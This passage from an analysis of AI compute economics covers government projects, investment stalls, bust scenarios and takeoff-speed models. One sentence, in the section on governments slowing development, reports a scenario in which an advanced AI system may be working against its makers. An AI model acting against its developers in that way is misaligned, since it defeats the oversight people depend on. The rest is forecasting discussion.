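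If the result carried over to chips, doubling demand would raise productivity by 26%. It probably wouldn't carry over in full, because aircraft makers had been building planes almost by hand, while chip factories already run some of the most standardised production lines. Ilzetzki's work is still a reason not to treat today's chip capacity as a fixed limit during a long mobilisation.

Secrecy and procurement would slow governments down. After Einstein warned about atomic weapons in 1939, the US government took more than two years to start a full-scale programme. Aschenbrenner writes that the physicist Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his research, and that his colleague Leo Szilard thought official slowness had delayed the work by at least a year. In *AI 2027*, military contracts move slowly through the bureaucracy, and the leading company loses some staff over security clearances.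 Berg and Ho add that engineers have to run a series of smaller tests before a huge training run, and that a war over Taiwan could cut off the chip supply just when governments were most willing to pay for chips.

A merger of the leading companies would also end the rivalry between them. In the BIS model, that rivalry inflates investment by about 50%. If a national project removed all of that excess, private spending would fall by a third, or about $260 billion a year for the five cloud companies. As a share of GDP, that is more than twice what the Manhattan Project spent at its peak. Companies might cut back before the merger if they expected the government to seize their data centres. Competition with another country could replace the lost rivalry, but only if the government were willing to fund the investment.

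Governments could get involved without starting a national project. A commenter on *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, thinks military and intelligence services will inevitably get involved, partly because large training clusters are as hard to hide as uranium enrichment plants. But security services could guard or inspect those clusters without paying for them.

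Governments could also use their control to slow development. In *AI 2027*, the government joins a committee that oversees the leading company, and researchers ask the committee to stop using the most advanced system because it may be working against its makers. Aschenbrenner wants a national project partly so that its leaders could delay a training run if safety tests gave unclear results, and he mentions a three-month delay. That would use up a third of the nine months that the leading company gains from pooling in *AI 2027*.

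## What if investment stalls before the returns arrive?

An investment stall is a period in which spending on AI compute stops growing or falls before AI brings transformative returns. It can happen without anyone intending it, unlike a government's decision to slow AI. Takeoff models rarely include a stall. In the Full Takeoff Model (FTM), for example, the share of world output spent on compute keeps rising until it reaches the model's cap.

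### How a stall could begin

Each step in capability costs several times as much as the last. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute for a frontier training run costs about $500 million, and the next generation of models will need $1 billion to $10 billion. Suppose a company's revenue doubles every year while the cost of its training runs grows 3.5x a year. Training that takes 5% of revenue this year would take 82% in five years. Long before then, the company would need faster sales growth, more outside money or cheaper training runs.

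Spending on chips can fall even when sales don't, because chip orders depend on how fast buyers want their total compute to grow. In a simple example, the world has 100 units of AI compute, buyers added 72 of them this year, and chips lose 30% of their capacity annually, as GATE assumes. If buyers want 250 units next year, they must order 180, since only 70 of the old ones will remain. If they want 120, they need to order only 50. When a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute as it did a year earlier, those 50 units cost about half as much as this year's 72, so buyers would halve their spending while increasing their compute by 20%. With these numbers, spending falls whenever buyers want their compute to grow less than about 1.7x in a year.

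If orders fell, chipmakers and cloud companies would earn less, and the chips that secure their loans would lose value. Lenders would then offer less money, and orders would fall again. Stan (2026), in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*, reports the International Monetary Fund's concern that circular deals would make this worse.

Long construction times add to the danger because investors have to commit more money before they see results. In an article on lead times, Epoch AI argues that investors prefer to expand in steps of about tenfold and check the returns after each one. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. Each step also takes longer than the last. A company can buy tens of thousands of chips in about half a year, but a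 new chip factory takes four to five years. Data centres ordered during the boom would also keep opening after demand had weakened.

Epoch AI estimates that these delays would postpone OpenAI's first trillion-dollar stock of compute from about 2030 to 2035. That five-year delay is doubtful. OpenAI had about $15 billion of compute in 2025, so it needed a little under two tenfold increases, and an extra year for each would add only about two years. Epoch AI's later date requires the delays to compound. The article also mentions an extra eight months per tenfold increase instead of a year, and says that four months is plausible. The slowdown hasn't appeared so far. OpenAI's stock of compute was growing 2.2x a year when Epoch AI made the estimate, and the company has since planned to triple its compute spending in 2026.

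### Levelling off, falling or slowing on purpose

Spending could level off without a crash. Analysts expect the five largest cloud companies to spend roughly the same amount each year from 2027 to 2030. The IMF's main forecast for the world economy also assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*).

In a separate IMF scenario, AI disappoints or AI companies earn much less than expected, and investors lose confidence. American investment drops, Asian exports suffer and share prices collapse, according to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026) ("The IMF works through three endings for the AI boom"). 葛 (2026), in *IMF答一财：AI概念股若遭抛售恐殃及实体经济* ("The IMF answers Yicai: a sell-off in AI shares could hurt the real economy"), reports that by 2028 world output is up to 0.4 percentage points lower, investment 1.3 points lower and consumption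 0.6 points lower.

If the middle figure means 1.3% of the roughly $30 trillion that the world invests each year, investment falls by about $400 billion, or two fifths of what the world is spending on AI data centres in 2026. The IMF doesn't estimate how likely the scenario is and stresses that it isn't a forecast.

Modellers should distinguish an investment stall from a slowdown that companies choose for safety or that a law imposes. *AI in 2030*, from Epoch AI, groups tight regulation with investor sentiment as a change in how society coordinates AI development, but money and chips remain available during a deliberate slowdown. Developers could use the chips to serve customers or test existing models, and resume training as soon as the restriction ended. After a bust, they would first have to win back lenders, and manufacturers would have to restart production lines. A strict law could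 still cause a stall if it lowered expected revenue so far that investors withdrew.

### How slower compute would delay AI

Whitfill and colleagues give the most direct estimate of what a slowdown would do. They measure progress by the "time horizon" of AI agents, a metric from the research organisation METR. An agent's time horizon is how long a person would need for a software task that the agent completes in half of its attempts. Time horizons doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

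Their model connects the time horizon to compute in two ways. Training compute makes a model more capable directly:

time horizon = F(algorithm efficiency × training compute)

Experiments also need compute, and they lead to better algorithms:

growth of algorithm efficiency = constant × (experimental compute)^λ / (algorithm efficiency)^β

The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly further improvements become harder to find. If experimental compute grows steadily, algorithms end up improving at λ/β times its growth rate. When training and experimental compute grow at the same pace, the two equations combine into

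growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Here γ is the percentage increase in the time horizon from 1% more training compute with the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.45 and use an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. The time horizon and OpenAI's research compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which in this model means γ stayed constant. If γ stays constant, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the time horizon.

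Whitfill and colleagues tested the theory on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family includes models of several sizes trained with the same methods, so differences in compute explain most of the differences in ability. On a logarithmic scale, a single slope accounted for 91% of the variation in time horizon within the groups they compared, and for 95% after they adjusted for models whose amount of training data didn't suit their size. But they had only 30 data points and inferred most of the time horizons from other tests, and the line flattened somewhat among the largest models. They describe the evidence as consistent with the theory but not decisive.

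The paper examines one slowdown, taken from OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending to 2030. Under this forecast, OpenAI's compute grows at about its past rate until roughly 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Whitfill and colleagues assume growth stays at its 2029–2030 rate after 2030 and that computation per dollar keeps improving as it did from 2018 to 2025.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the past trend |
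|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% reliability, if extra compute helps less and less | 7 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% reliability | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If growth halved two years from now, a milestone four years away on the old trend would arrive in six years, and one eight years away would arrive in 14.

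The second row of the table comes from a variant in which γ falls as compute grows. This variant fits the flattening among large models slightly better. Changing this one assumption more than triples the delay, so the exact dates are very uncertain.

Whitfill and colleagues don't consider a flat budget, but their formula can be used for a rough estimate. OpenAI's research compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate. If the budget stayed flat and a dollar bought 1.43 times as much computation each year, the time horizon would double about every 23 months instead of every seven.

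The strongest objection to the model is that it leaves out researchers and treats experimental compute as the only input to better algorithms. Adding human researchers changes little, since halving compute growth would then cut progress by about 45% instead of 50%. Adding AI researchers could change much more. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that AI could improve its own algorithms at an accelerating pace without extra hardware, and that there is a good chance a shortage of compute would not prevent this. Whitfill and colleagues explicitly assume that this won't happen.

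Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI doesn't yet contribute enough to research to keep progress accelerating without more compute, so a stall now would probably slow AI progress. But AI's contribution has been rising, and if it became large enough before investors withdrew, progress could speed up even while spending fell.

### What carries on

Existing chips would keep running if investment stalled. The table uses the earlier example of 100 units of compute to show how much would remain. In this example, chips lose 30% of their capacity each year, and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute as it did the year before.

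| Spending after the boom | Compute after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast enough for compute to keep growing 2.5x a year | 250 | 625 | 1,563 |
| Stays level | 171 | 261 | 380 |
| Halves, then stays level | 120 | 155 | 207 |
| Stops completely | 70 | 49 | 34 |

If spending halves, total compute still doubles in three years. It shrinks in the first year only if spending falls by more than 70%. The main loss is forgone growth, since the total of 207 units after three years is about an eighth of what a continued boom would have supplied.

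The 30% figure includes chips that owners replace because better ones have come out. During a bust, owners would have less reason to replace them, so old chips might stay in use longer. Chips have no agreed lifespan. youngju.dev (2026), a personal blog, describes a dispute over whether companies should spread a chip's cost over four years or six, a choice that changes the yearly profits of the largest cloud companies by tens of billions of dollars.

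Compute would also become cheaper to rent. A cloud company with idle chips gains by renting them out at any price above its running costs, so AI developers could buy more compute with the same budget. This would shift much of the damage from developers to data-centre owners and their lenders. Developers with long contracts would benefit less. Anthropic, for example, would presumably have to honour its $895 billion of commitments at the prices it agreed during the boom. The largest training run could also keep growing for a while if a surviving company took a bigger share of the world's chips.

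If compute stopped growing, algorithms would keep improving, though more slowly. Whitfill and colleagues' underlying equation has progress slowing gradually, although their formula for steady growth would imply that it stops. If β is 1, efficiency rises by the same absolute amount each year while experimental compute is constant. Starting from their estimate of 3.5x a year, algorithms would be 4.8 times as efficient after three years, compared with 43 times at the old pace. The starting rate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.9x to 37x. An older report on the limits of compute growth by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that better algorithms and chips were unlikely to make up fully for a slowdown. CSET expected researchers to turn towards systems for specific purposes, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

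### Lessons from railways and telecommunications

Investment in new infrastructure has sometimes taken many years to recover from a bust. American railway companies built more than 7,000 miles of track in the busiest year before the financial panic of 1873, but fewer than 2,000 miles in 1875, and they didn't pass the earlier peak until 1881. American telecoms companies roughly halved their capital expenditure between 2000 and 2003, and two decades later it was still below its 2000 level in dollar terms.

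In both cases the assets outlasted the companies that had paid for them. Many railways went bankrupt in the 1870s, but creditors and new owners reorganised them and trains kept running on the track. After the telecoms companies WorldCom and Global Crossing failed in 2002, other firms took over their cables at a small fraction of the original cost. Much of the fibre-optic cable from the boom had never carried traffic, but internet companies later used some of it to deliver video and cloud services.

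AI chips would be worth much less to later owners. If buyers stopped ordering for eight years, about as long as railway construction took to recover, chips that lose 30% of their capacity a year would retain only 6% of it. The buildings and power infrastructure, about a third of the cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's typical AI campus, would still be useful. Grid connections take years to obtain, so reusing these sites could make the next expansion considerably faster.

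Because chips have short lives, a glut of AI compute would also clear sooner than the glut of telecoms cable did. Telecoms companies had little reason to lay new cable while the old cable was unused and in good condition. If the world had twice as much AI compute as customers wanted, two years without purchases would remove the excess, even if demand didn't grow. A pause in AI investment therefore seems more likely to last two or three years than two decades, provided that lenders resume lending when demand recovers.

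A bust could still slow AI progress more than the dotcom crash slowed the internet. A reader of Benjamin Todd's newsletter argues this in a comment, noting that AI progress has depended on rapid growth in both investment and the number of people entering the field. Internet companies could build better services on existing cables. AI developers can also build better services on existing models, but more capable models have so far required more compute.

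### Is a bust near?

The warning signs in autumn 2026 came mainly from financial markets. *How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?* (Ma, 2026) reports that shares in the cloud company CoreWeave fell sharply in October while the cost of insuring its debt surged. Bond yields had reached their highest level in more than 20 years, and the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates. Two Australian data-centre companies suspended plans to sell shares, blaming volatile markets, according to 凤凰网. *Bubble or Boom?* (Sterling, 2026) reports that China's technology-heavy STAR 50 index had fallen about 40% from its midyear peak by late October.

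AI companies have become more vulnerable to such changes in mood because they are borrowing more. Georgieva (2026), who heads the IMF, writes in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* that the largest cloud companies' share of new investment-grade bonds rose from less than 1% to 10% in two years. Another tenfold rise would take up the entire market, so their borrowing can't keep growing at this pace. She names disappointing revenue, an unsettling incident with a frontier model and a major cyberattack as possible triggers for a correction.

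Other evidence suggests that demand is still strong. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and its spending has been growing 4x a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Investors were also willing to fund the company. It was valued at about $1.76 trillion at the close of its first day of trading in November, according to Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026).

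Earlier predictions of a crash have done badly. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* records a bet between Remmelt and Marcus on whether one would happen by the end of 2026. Remmelt would win if two of three conditions were met: yearly revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, yearly revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, and quarterly data-centre revenue below $8.5 billion at the chipmaker Nvidia. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, OpenAI's revenue was six times its yearly threshold and Anthropic's was more than 40 times its own. But the thresholds were so low that a severe crash in late 2026 could leave all three companies above them.

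In Ma's article, Dan Greenhaus, a strategist at Solus Alternative Asset Management, makes a similar point about false alarms. He regards CoreWeave as an unusually risky borrower and doesn't take its troubles as a sign of imminent collapse. But he doubts that AI companies can keep raising money indefinitely as interest rates rise, and he doesn't know what rate would be too high.

The two kinds of evidence are compatible because they refer to different times. Recent chip sales reflect orders placed months earlier, so they are of little use for predicting spending in 2028. Borrowing costs react sooner but produce many false alarms. Hardware that buyers can't use is another sign to watch. Sterling describes AI equipment sitting in warehouses until electricity is available, and buyers with enough chips in storage could pause their orders even while their own customers wanted more AI.

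If lenders withdrew, the largest companies could still pay for most of their plans. In the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $45 billion more than their operations brought in, while Microsoft had cash left over. The four plan to spend up to $740 billion in 2026, or about $185 billion a quarter. Without outside money or savings, they would have had to cut that by roughly 25%. The world's stock of AI compute would still grow after a cut of that size, as long as smaller buyers didn't collapse. For spending to fall by more than 70%, the large companies' own managers would have to lose faith in AI.

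## How far do spending assumptions move the dates?

Extra spending brings a milestone forward by the time that other growth would have needed to supply the same compute. If one forecaster always expects a larger compute budget than another by a constant ratio, then

years gained = log10(ratio of the budgets) / growth of effective compute in OOMs a year

Doubling the budget adds 0.3 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute, which saves less time the faster effective compute is growing. If it grows 0.4 OOMs a year, doubling the budget brings every milestone forward by nine months. At one OOM a year, which is Korinek's estimate of the recent pace, it saves less than four months.

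The five largest cloud companies will spend about 2.6 times as much in 2026 as they would have if their budgets had grown 22% a year since 2023. If the stock of AI compute were larger by the same factor, milestones would come a year sooner at the slower pace and five months sooner at the faster one. Both figures are too high because the stock also includes chips from earlier years.

### The comparison with Bio Anchors

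Using the same range of estimates for how much compute AI needs as Bio Anchors, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (FTM) gives a median date of 2043 for AI that could do all cognitive tasks, ten years before the Bio Anchors date of 2053. Davidson attributes about two years of the difference to faster growth in the share of world output spent on the largest training run, and about six to the help that early AI gives to research and economic growth.

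With his best guess of 10^36 operations for full automation, the date moves from 2050 to 2044. The shift is six years rather than eight, presumably because the FTM includes some delays that Bio Anchors leaves out. The 2050 date is for transformative AI, which is easier to reach than full automation, so the shift would be larger if both dates were for the same milestone.

A rough calculation supports the two-year figure. The FTM's cap on spending for a single run is about four times the cap in Bio Anchors, a difference of 0.6 OOMs. Once spending reaches the cap in Bio Anchors, effective compute grows by 0.26 OOMs a year, so making up the difference would take 2.3 years. The match is partly luck, because AI in the FTM usually reaches full automation before the cost of a run reaches the FTM's cap.

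The six years also include the effect of some extra spending. In the FTM, early AI makes the world economy grow faster, and spending on compute grows faster as a result. If economic growth rises from 3% to 7% a year, spending growth rises by the same four percentage points. Replacing the FTM's spending rule with a fixed schedule would therefore remove the two years and part of the six.

Spending has a larger effect on the length of takeoff in Bio Anchors. According to the full *Takeoff speeds report*, spending, chips and algorithms in that model each contribute about 28% annual growth at first. Spending growth falls to 3% a year once spending reaches its cap. Crossing 4 orders of magnitude takes 11 years at the combined growth rate before the cap and 15 years at the rate after it.

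### Taking spending out of the calculation

In Davidson's toy calculation, which leaves out help from AI, spending on chips grows 22% a year and supplies about 0.1 of the 0.4 orders of magnitude of annual growth. Better chips and better algorithms supply the other 0.3. A tenfold rise in the fraction of the world's compute that goes into the largest training run adds further growth.

| Growth in compute spending | OOMs left for other growth to cross | OOMs a year | Years |
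|---|---|---|---|
| More chips, and a larger fraction in one run | 3 | 0.4 | 7.5 |
| Only a larger fraction in one run | 3 | 0.3 | 10 |
| Neither | 4 | 0.3 | 13 |

The last two times are slightly too long because computation per dollar improves faster as research accumulates, so its average growth is higher over a longer period. Accounting for that acceleration year by year shortens them to 9.4 and 11.8 years.

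If research budgets had also stayed on their old trend, chips and algorithms together would improve by only 0.22 OOMs a year, and the crossing would take 18 years. Faster growth in research spending cuts that to about 12 years, and growth in compute spending cuts it to 7.5. Investment growth therefore more than halves the time to the crossing in this calculation, though no single part of it dominates.

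### Where the investment parameters rank

Davidson also moved each of the FTM's parameters from a conservative to an aggressive value while holding the others fixed, and listed the seven that matter most for takeoff speed. Two of the seven describe what research money achieves: how much faster progress becomes when research effort doubles, and how much better algorithms get as research accumulates. Both matter more for takeoff speed than any growth rate for investment or cap on spending, none of which made the list.

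The toy calculation suggests why the investment rates rank low. The table shows the effect of varying them one at a time across the ranges Davidson gave, assuming a distance of 4 orders of magnitude and no help from AI.

| Growth rate varied | Slow value | Fast value | Years at slow value | Years at fast value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 10% | 40% | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| Fraction of compute in the largest run | 55% | 450% | 7.5 | 7.5 |
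| Hardware research | 8% | 35% | 8.4 | 6.0 |
| Software research | 15% | 40% | 8.5 | 6.3 |
| All four together | | | 11.7 | 4.8 |

No single rate changes the result by more than two and a half years. By comparison, Davidson estimates that halving the distance, to 2 OOMs, would cut the time to two or three years. Help from AI would probably reduce the effect of each investment rate further. That help shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5 overall (1.7 to 4.5 across his scenarios).

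How fast the fraction rises makes no difference here, because even at the slow rate it rises tenfold in 4.2 years, well before the other factors have grown enough. Spending on chips has a similar limit. If it keeps growing at the recent 54% a year, it would reach the FTM's cap in 4.6 years and then grow only with the economy. The crossing would take 6.4 years, the same as at 40%. A faster rise brings the early milestones forward, but it doesn't change the date of full automation if spending would have reached the cap by then at the slower rate.

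Testing one parameter at a time understates the importance of investment, because the growth rates probably move together. Investors who become more optimistic about AI are likely to put more money into both chips and research, and Davidson's simulations assume a strong correlation. Moving all four rates together changes the crossing time by about seven years.

It also misses cases where spending matters only in combination with another factor. In the FTM, takeoffs of less than a year mostly occur either when the distance is short and developers still have plenty of room to expand the largest training run, or when AI research is substantially automated before takeoff begins. So although room to expand matters little on average, it greatly affects the chance of a very fast takeoff.

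### Why earlier spending can slow takeoff

If developers add compute before AI reaches the 20% threshold, takeoff starts sooner, but the progress needed from there to full automation stays the same. Earlier spending can therefore bring full automation sooner and still make takeoff longer.

Suppose developers wait until takeoff begins, when AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks, to raise the fraction of the world's compute used in one training run tenfold. They then cross the 4 OOMs to full automation in 7.5 years. If they had made the same increase beforehand, they would have reached the 20% threshold 2.5 years earlier, because 1 OOM takes that long at 0.4 OOMs a year, but crossing the 4 OOMs at that pace would then take ten years. Without help from AI, both paths reach full automation on the same date. With it, developers who spend early get there first, because AI that can do a fifth of cognitive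 tasks has been speeding up their research for longer.

The slower path also removes the possibility of a sudden jump. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson imagines a company or government making a deal with TSMC or Nvidia to buy most of a year's chips, then using them to train a model with 100 times as much compute as any before it. If going from 20% to 100% of tasks took only 2 OOMs more compute, that one run could be enough.

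At 450% a year, the fastest scale-up he finds conceivable, crossing the 2 OOMs would take about ten months even with no help from AI. If developers had already used up the room for expansion, it would take just over five years, because they would have to wait for more chips, better chips and better algorithms.

This kind of jump is most likely if advanced AI is easy to develop, because AI would then reach the 20% threshold while the largest run still used a tiny fraction of the world's chips. If it is hard to develop, companies will probably have expanded their runs long before that point.

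Davidson notes that, counterintuitively, developers could prevent the jump and make takeoff more gradual by scaling up before AI becomes very capable. He doesn't conclude that they should, because larger runs might alert investors to AI's potential. That could bring advanced AI forward by many years and leave less time for safety research and other preparation.

Developers have since scaled up a great deal. Epoch AI estimates that the largest run's share of the world's compute can now grow at most 40-fold, so developers can no longer achieve a 100-fold jump by buying up existing chips. Total spending on compute could still rise about tenfold before reaching the FTM's cap, but much of that rise couldn't happen until new factories were built.

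His warning about early scale-up also looks reasonable in hindsight, since the cloud companies' spending began rising steeply soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. The timing doesn't show how much of the increase GPT-4 caused.

### If software can improve itself on existing chips

Spending has much less effect on the dates once AI can improve its own algorithms quickly without new hardware. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, which then improve the algorithms further. If this loop keeps speeding up, Davidson calls it a software-only singularity.

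Whether it speeds up depends on r, the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, but twice as many AI researchers are available to do it. So

length of the next doubling / length of the last = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 2, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 71% as long as the one before. Davidson expects the first doubling after full automation to take a month or less. If it takes a month, eight doublings would make algorithms 256 times as efficient in 3.2 months. Even if the world's stock of chips were tripling every year, it would grow by only about a third in that time. Whether spending grows at 20% or 50% a year would therefore hardly affect the outcome.

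If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last. Progress on a fixed stock of chips then slows, and continued growth depends on buying more.

Davidson puts the chance of a software-only singularity at about 65% and guesses that it would improve software by 2 to 3 orders of magnitude. His estimates were about 85% and 5 orders of magnitude before he considered how a fixed supply of compute might limit progress. He worries partly because researchers have always had more compute for experiments each year, so past progress may exaggerate what they could do without that growth. For example, progress on the ImageNet image-recognition test implies an r of 2.9. If half of that progress depended on growing compute, r would fall to 1.45, which is still above 1, but Davidson expects returns to diminish by the time AI can do all the research.

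Spending would still affect when such a loop could start, because developers first have to train AI that is good enough at research, and Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI hasn't reached that level yet. More spending before the loop starts could make it and everything after it happen sooner, while the same money spent afterwards would add little to progress that was already much faster.

### If research needs more compute

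Compute spending has a larger effect on dates if researchers can't improve algorithms without running more experiments. Spending then increases effective compute in two ways, by paying for larger training runs and for the experiments that improve the algorithms used in them.

In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, with their ratio of 0.95, an extra ten percentage points of growth in research compute adds ten points to the growth of effective compute directly and another 9.5 through algorithms. Davidson's toy calculation counts only the direct effect, so if Whitfill and colleagues are right, it understates the effect of compute spending by almost half.

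Cunningham and colleagues show how a shortage of compute could also stop AI from accelerating its own development. In their basic model, progress keeps accelerating with no growth in compute or human labour if

a + b × c > 1

Here a is the percentage change in the pace of algorithmic improvement when algorithms are already 1% better, b is the percentage change in that pace when AI is 1% more capable, and c is the percentage change in AI's capability when algorithms are 1% better. Compute affects b, though it doesn't appear in the formula. If AI proposes many good ideas but researchers lack the chips to test them, making AI more capable does little to speed up research. More spending on experiments could then raise b and keep the loop going.

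Some algorithmic improvements may also need large training runs to have their full effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Gundlach and colleagues that training methods improve 2.5x a year for frontier models but only 1.5x for small ones, which is less than half as much in log terms. If developers stopped enlarging their runs, they might lose some of the progress that forecasters usually credit to algorithms. Treating spending and algorithms as separate sources of past growth would then understate how much depends on spending.

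These different views of research help explain why recent forecasts disagree about how much delay slower compute growth would cause. In the AI Futures Model, where most progress comes from software, slower growth in compute and labour together delays a superhuman coder by about a year. Whitfill and colleagues, who rule out self-accelerating software, find delays of two to seven years from slower compute growth alone. The two forecasts also use different milestones and slowdowns, so the research assumptions don't account for the whole gap.

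Better evidence on whether AI researchers can make up for a lack of experiments would narrow the disagreement. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Whitfill and Wu tried in 2025 to use changes in the relative prices of labour and experimental compute to measure how easily AI companies can substitute labour for compute, but the results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish how much compute they use for experiments, by type of research and over time.
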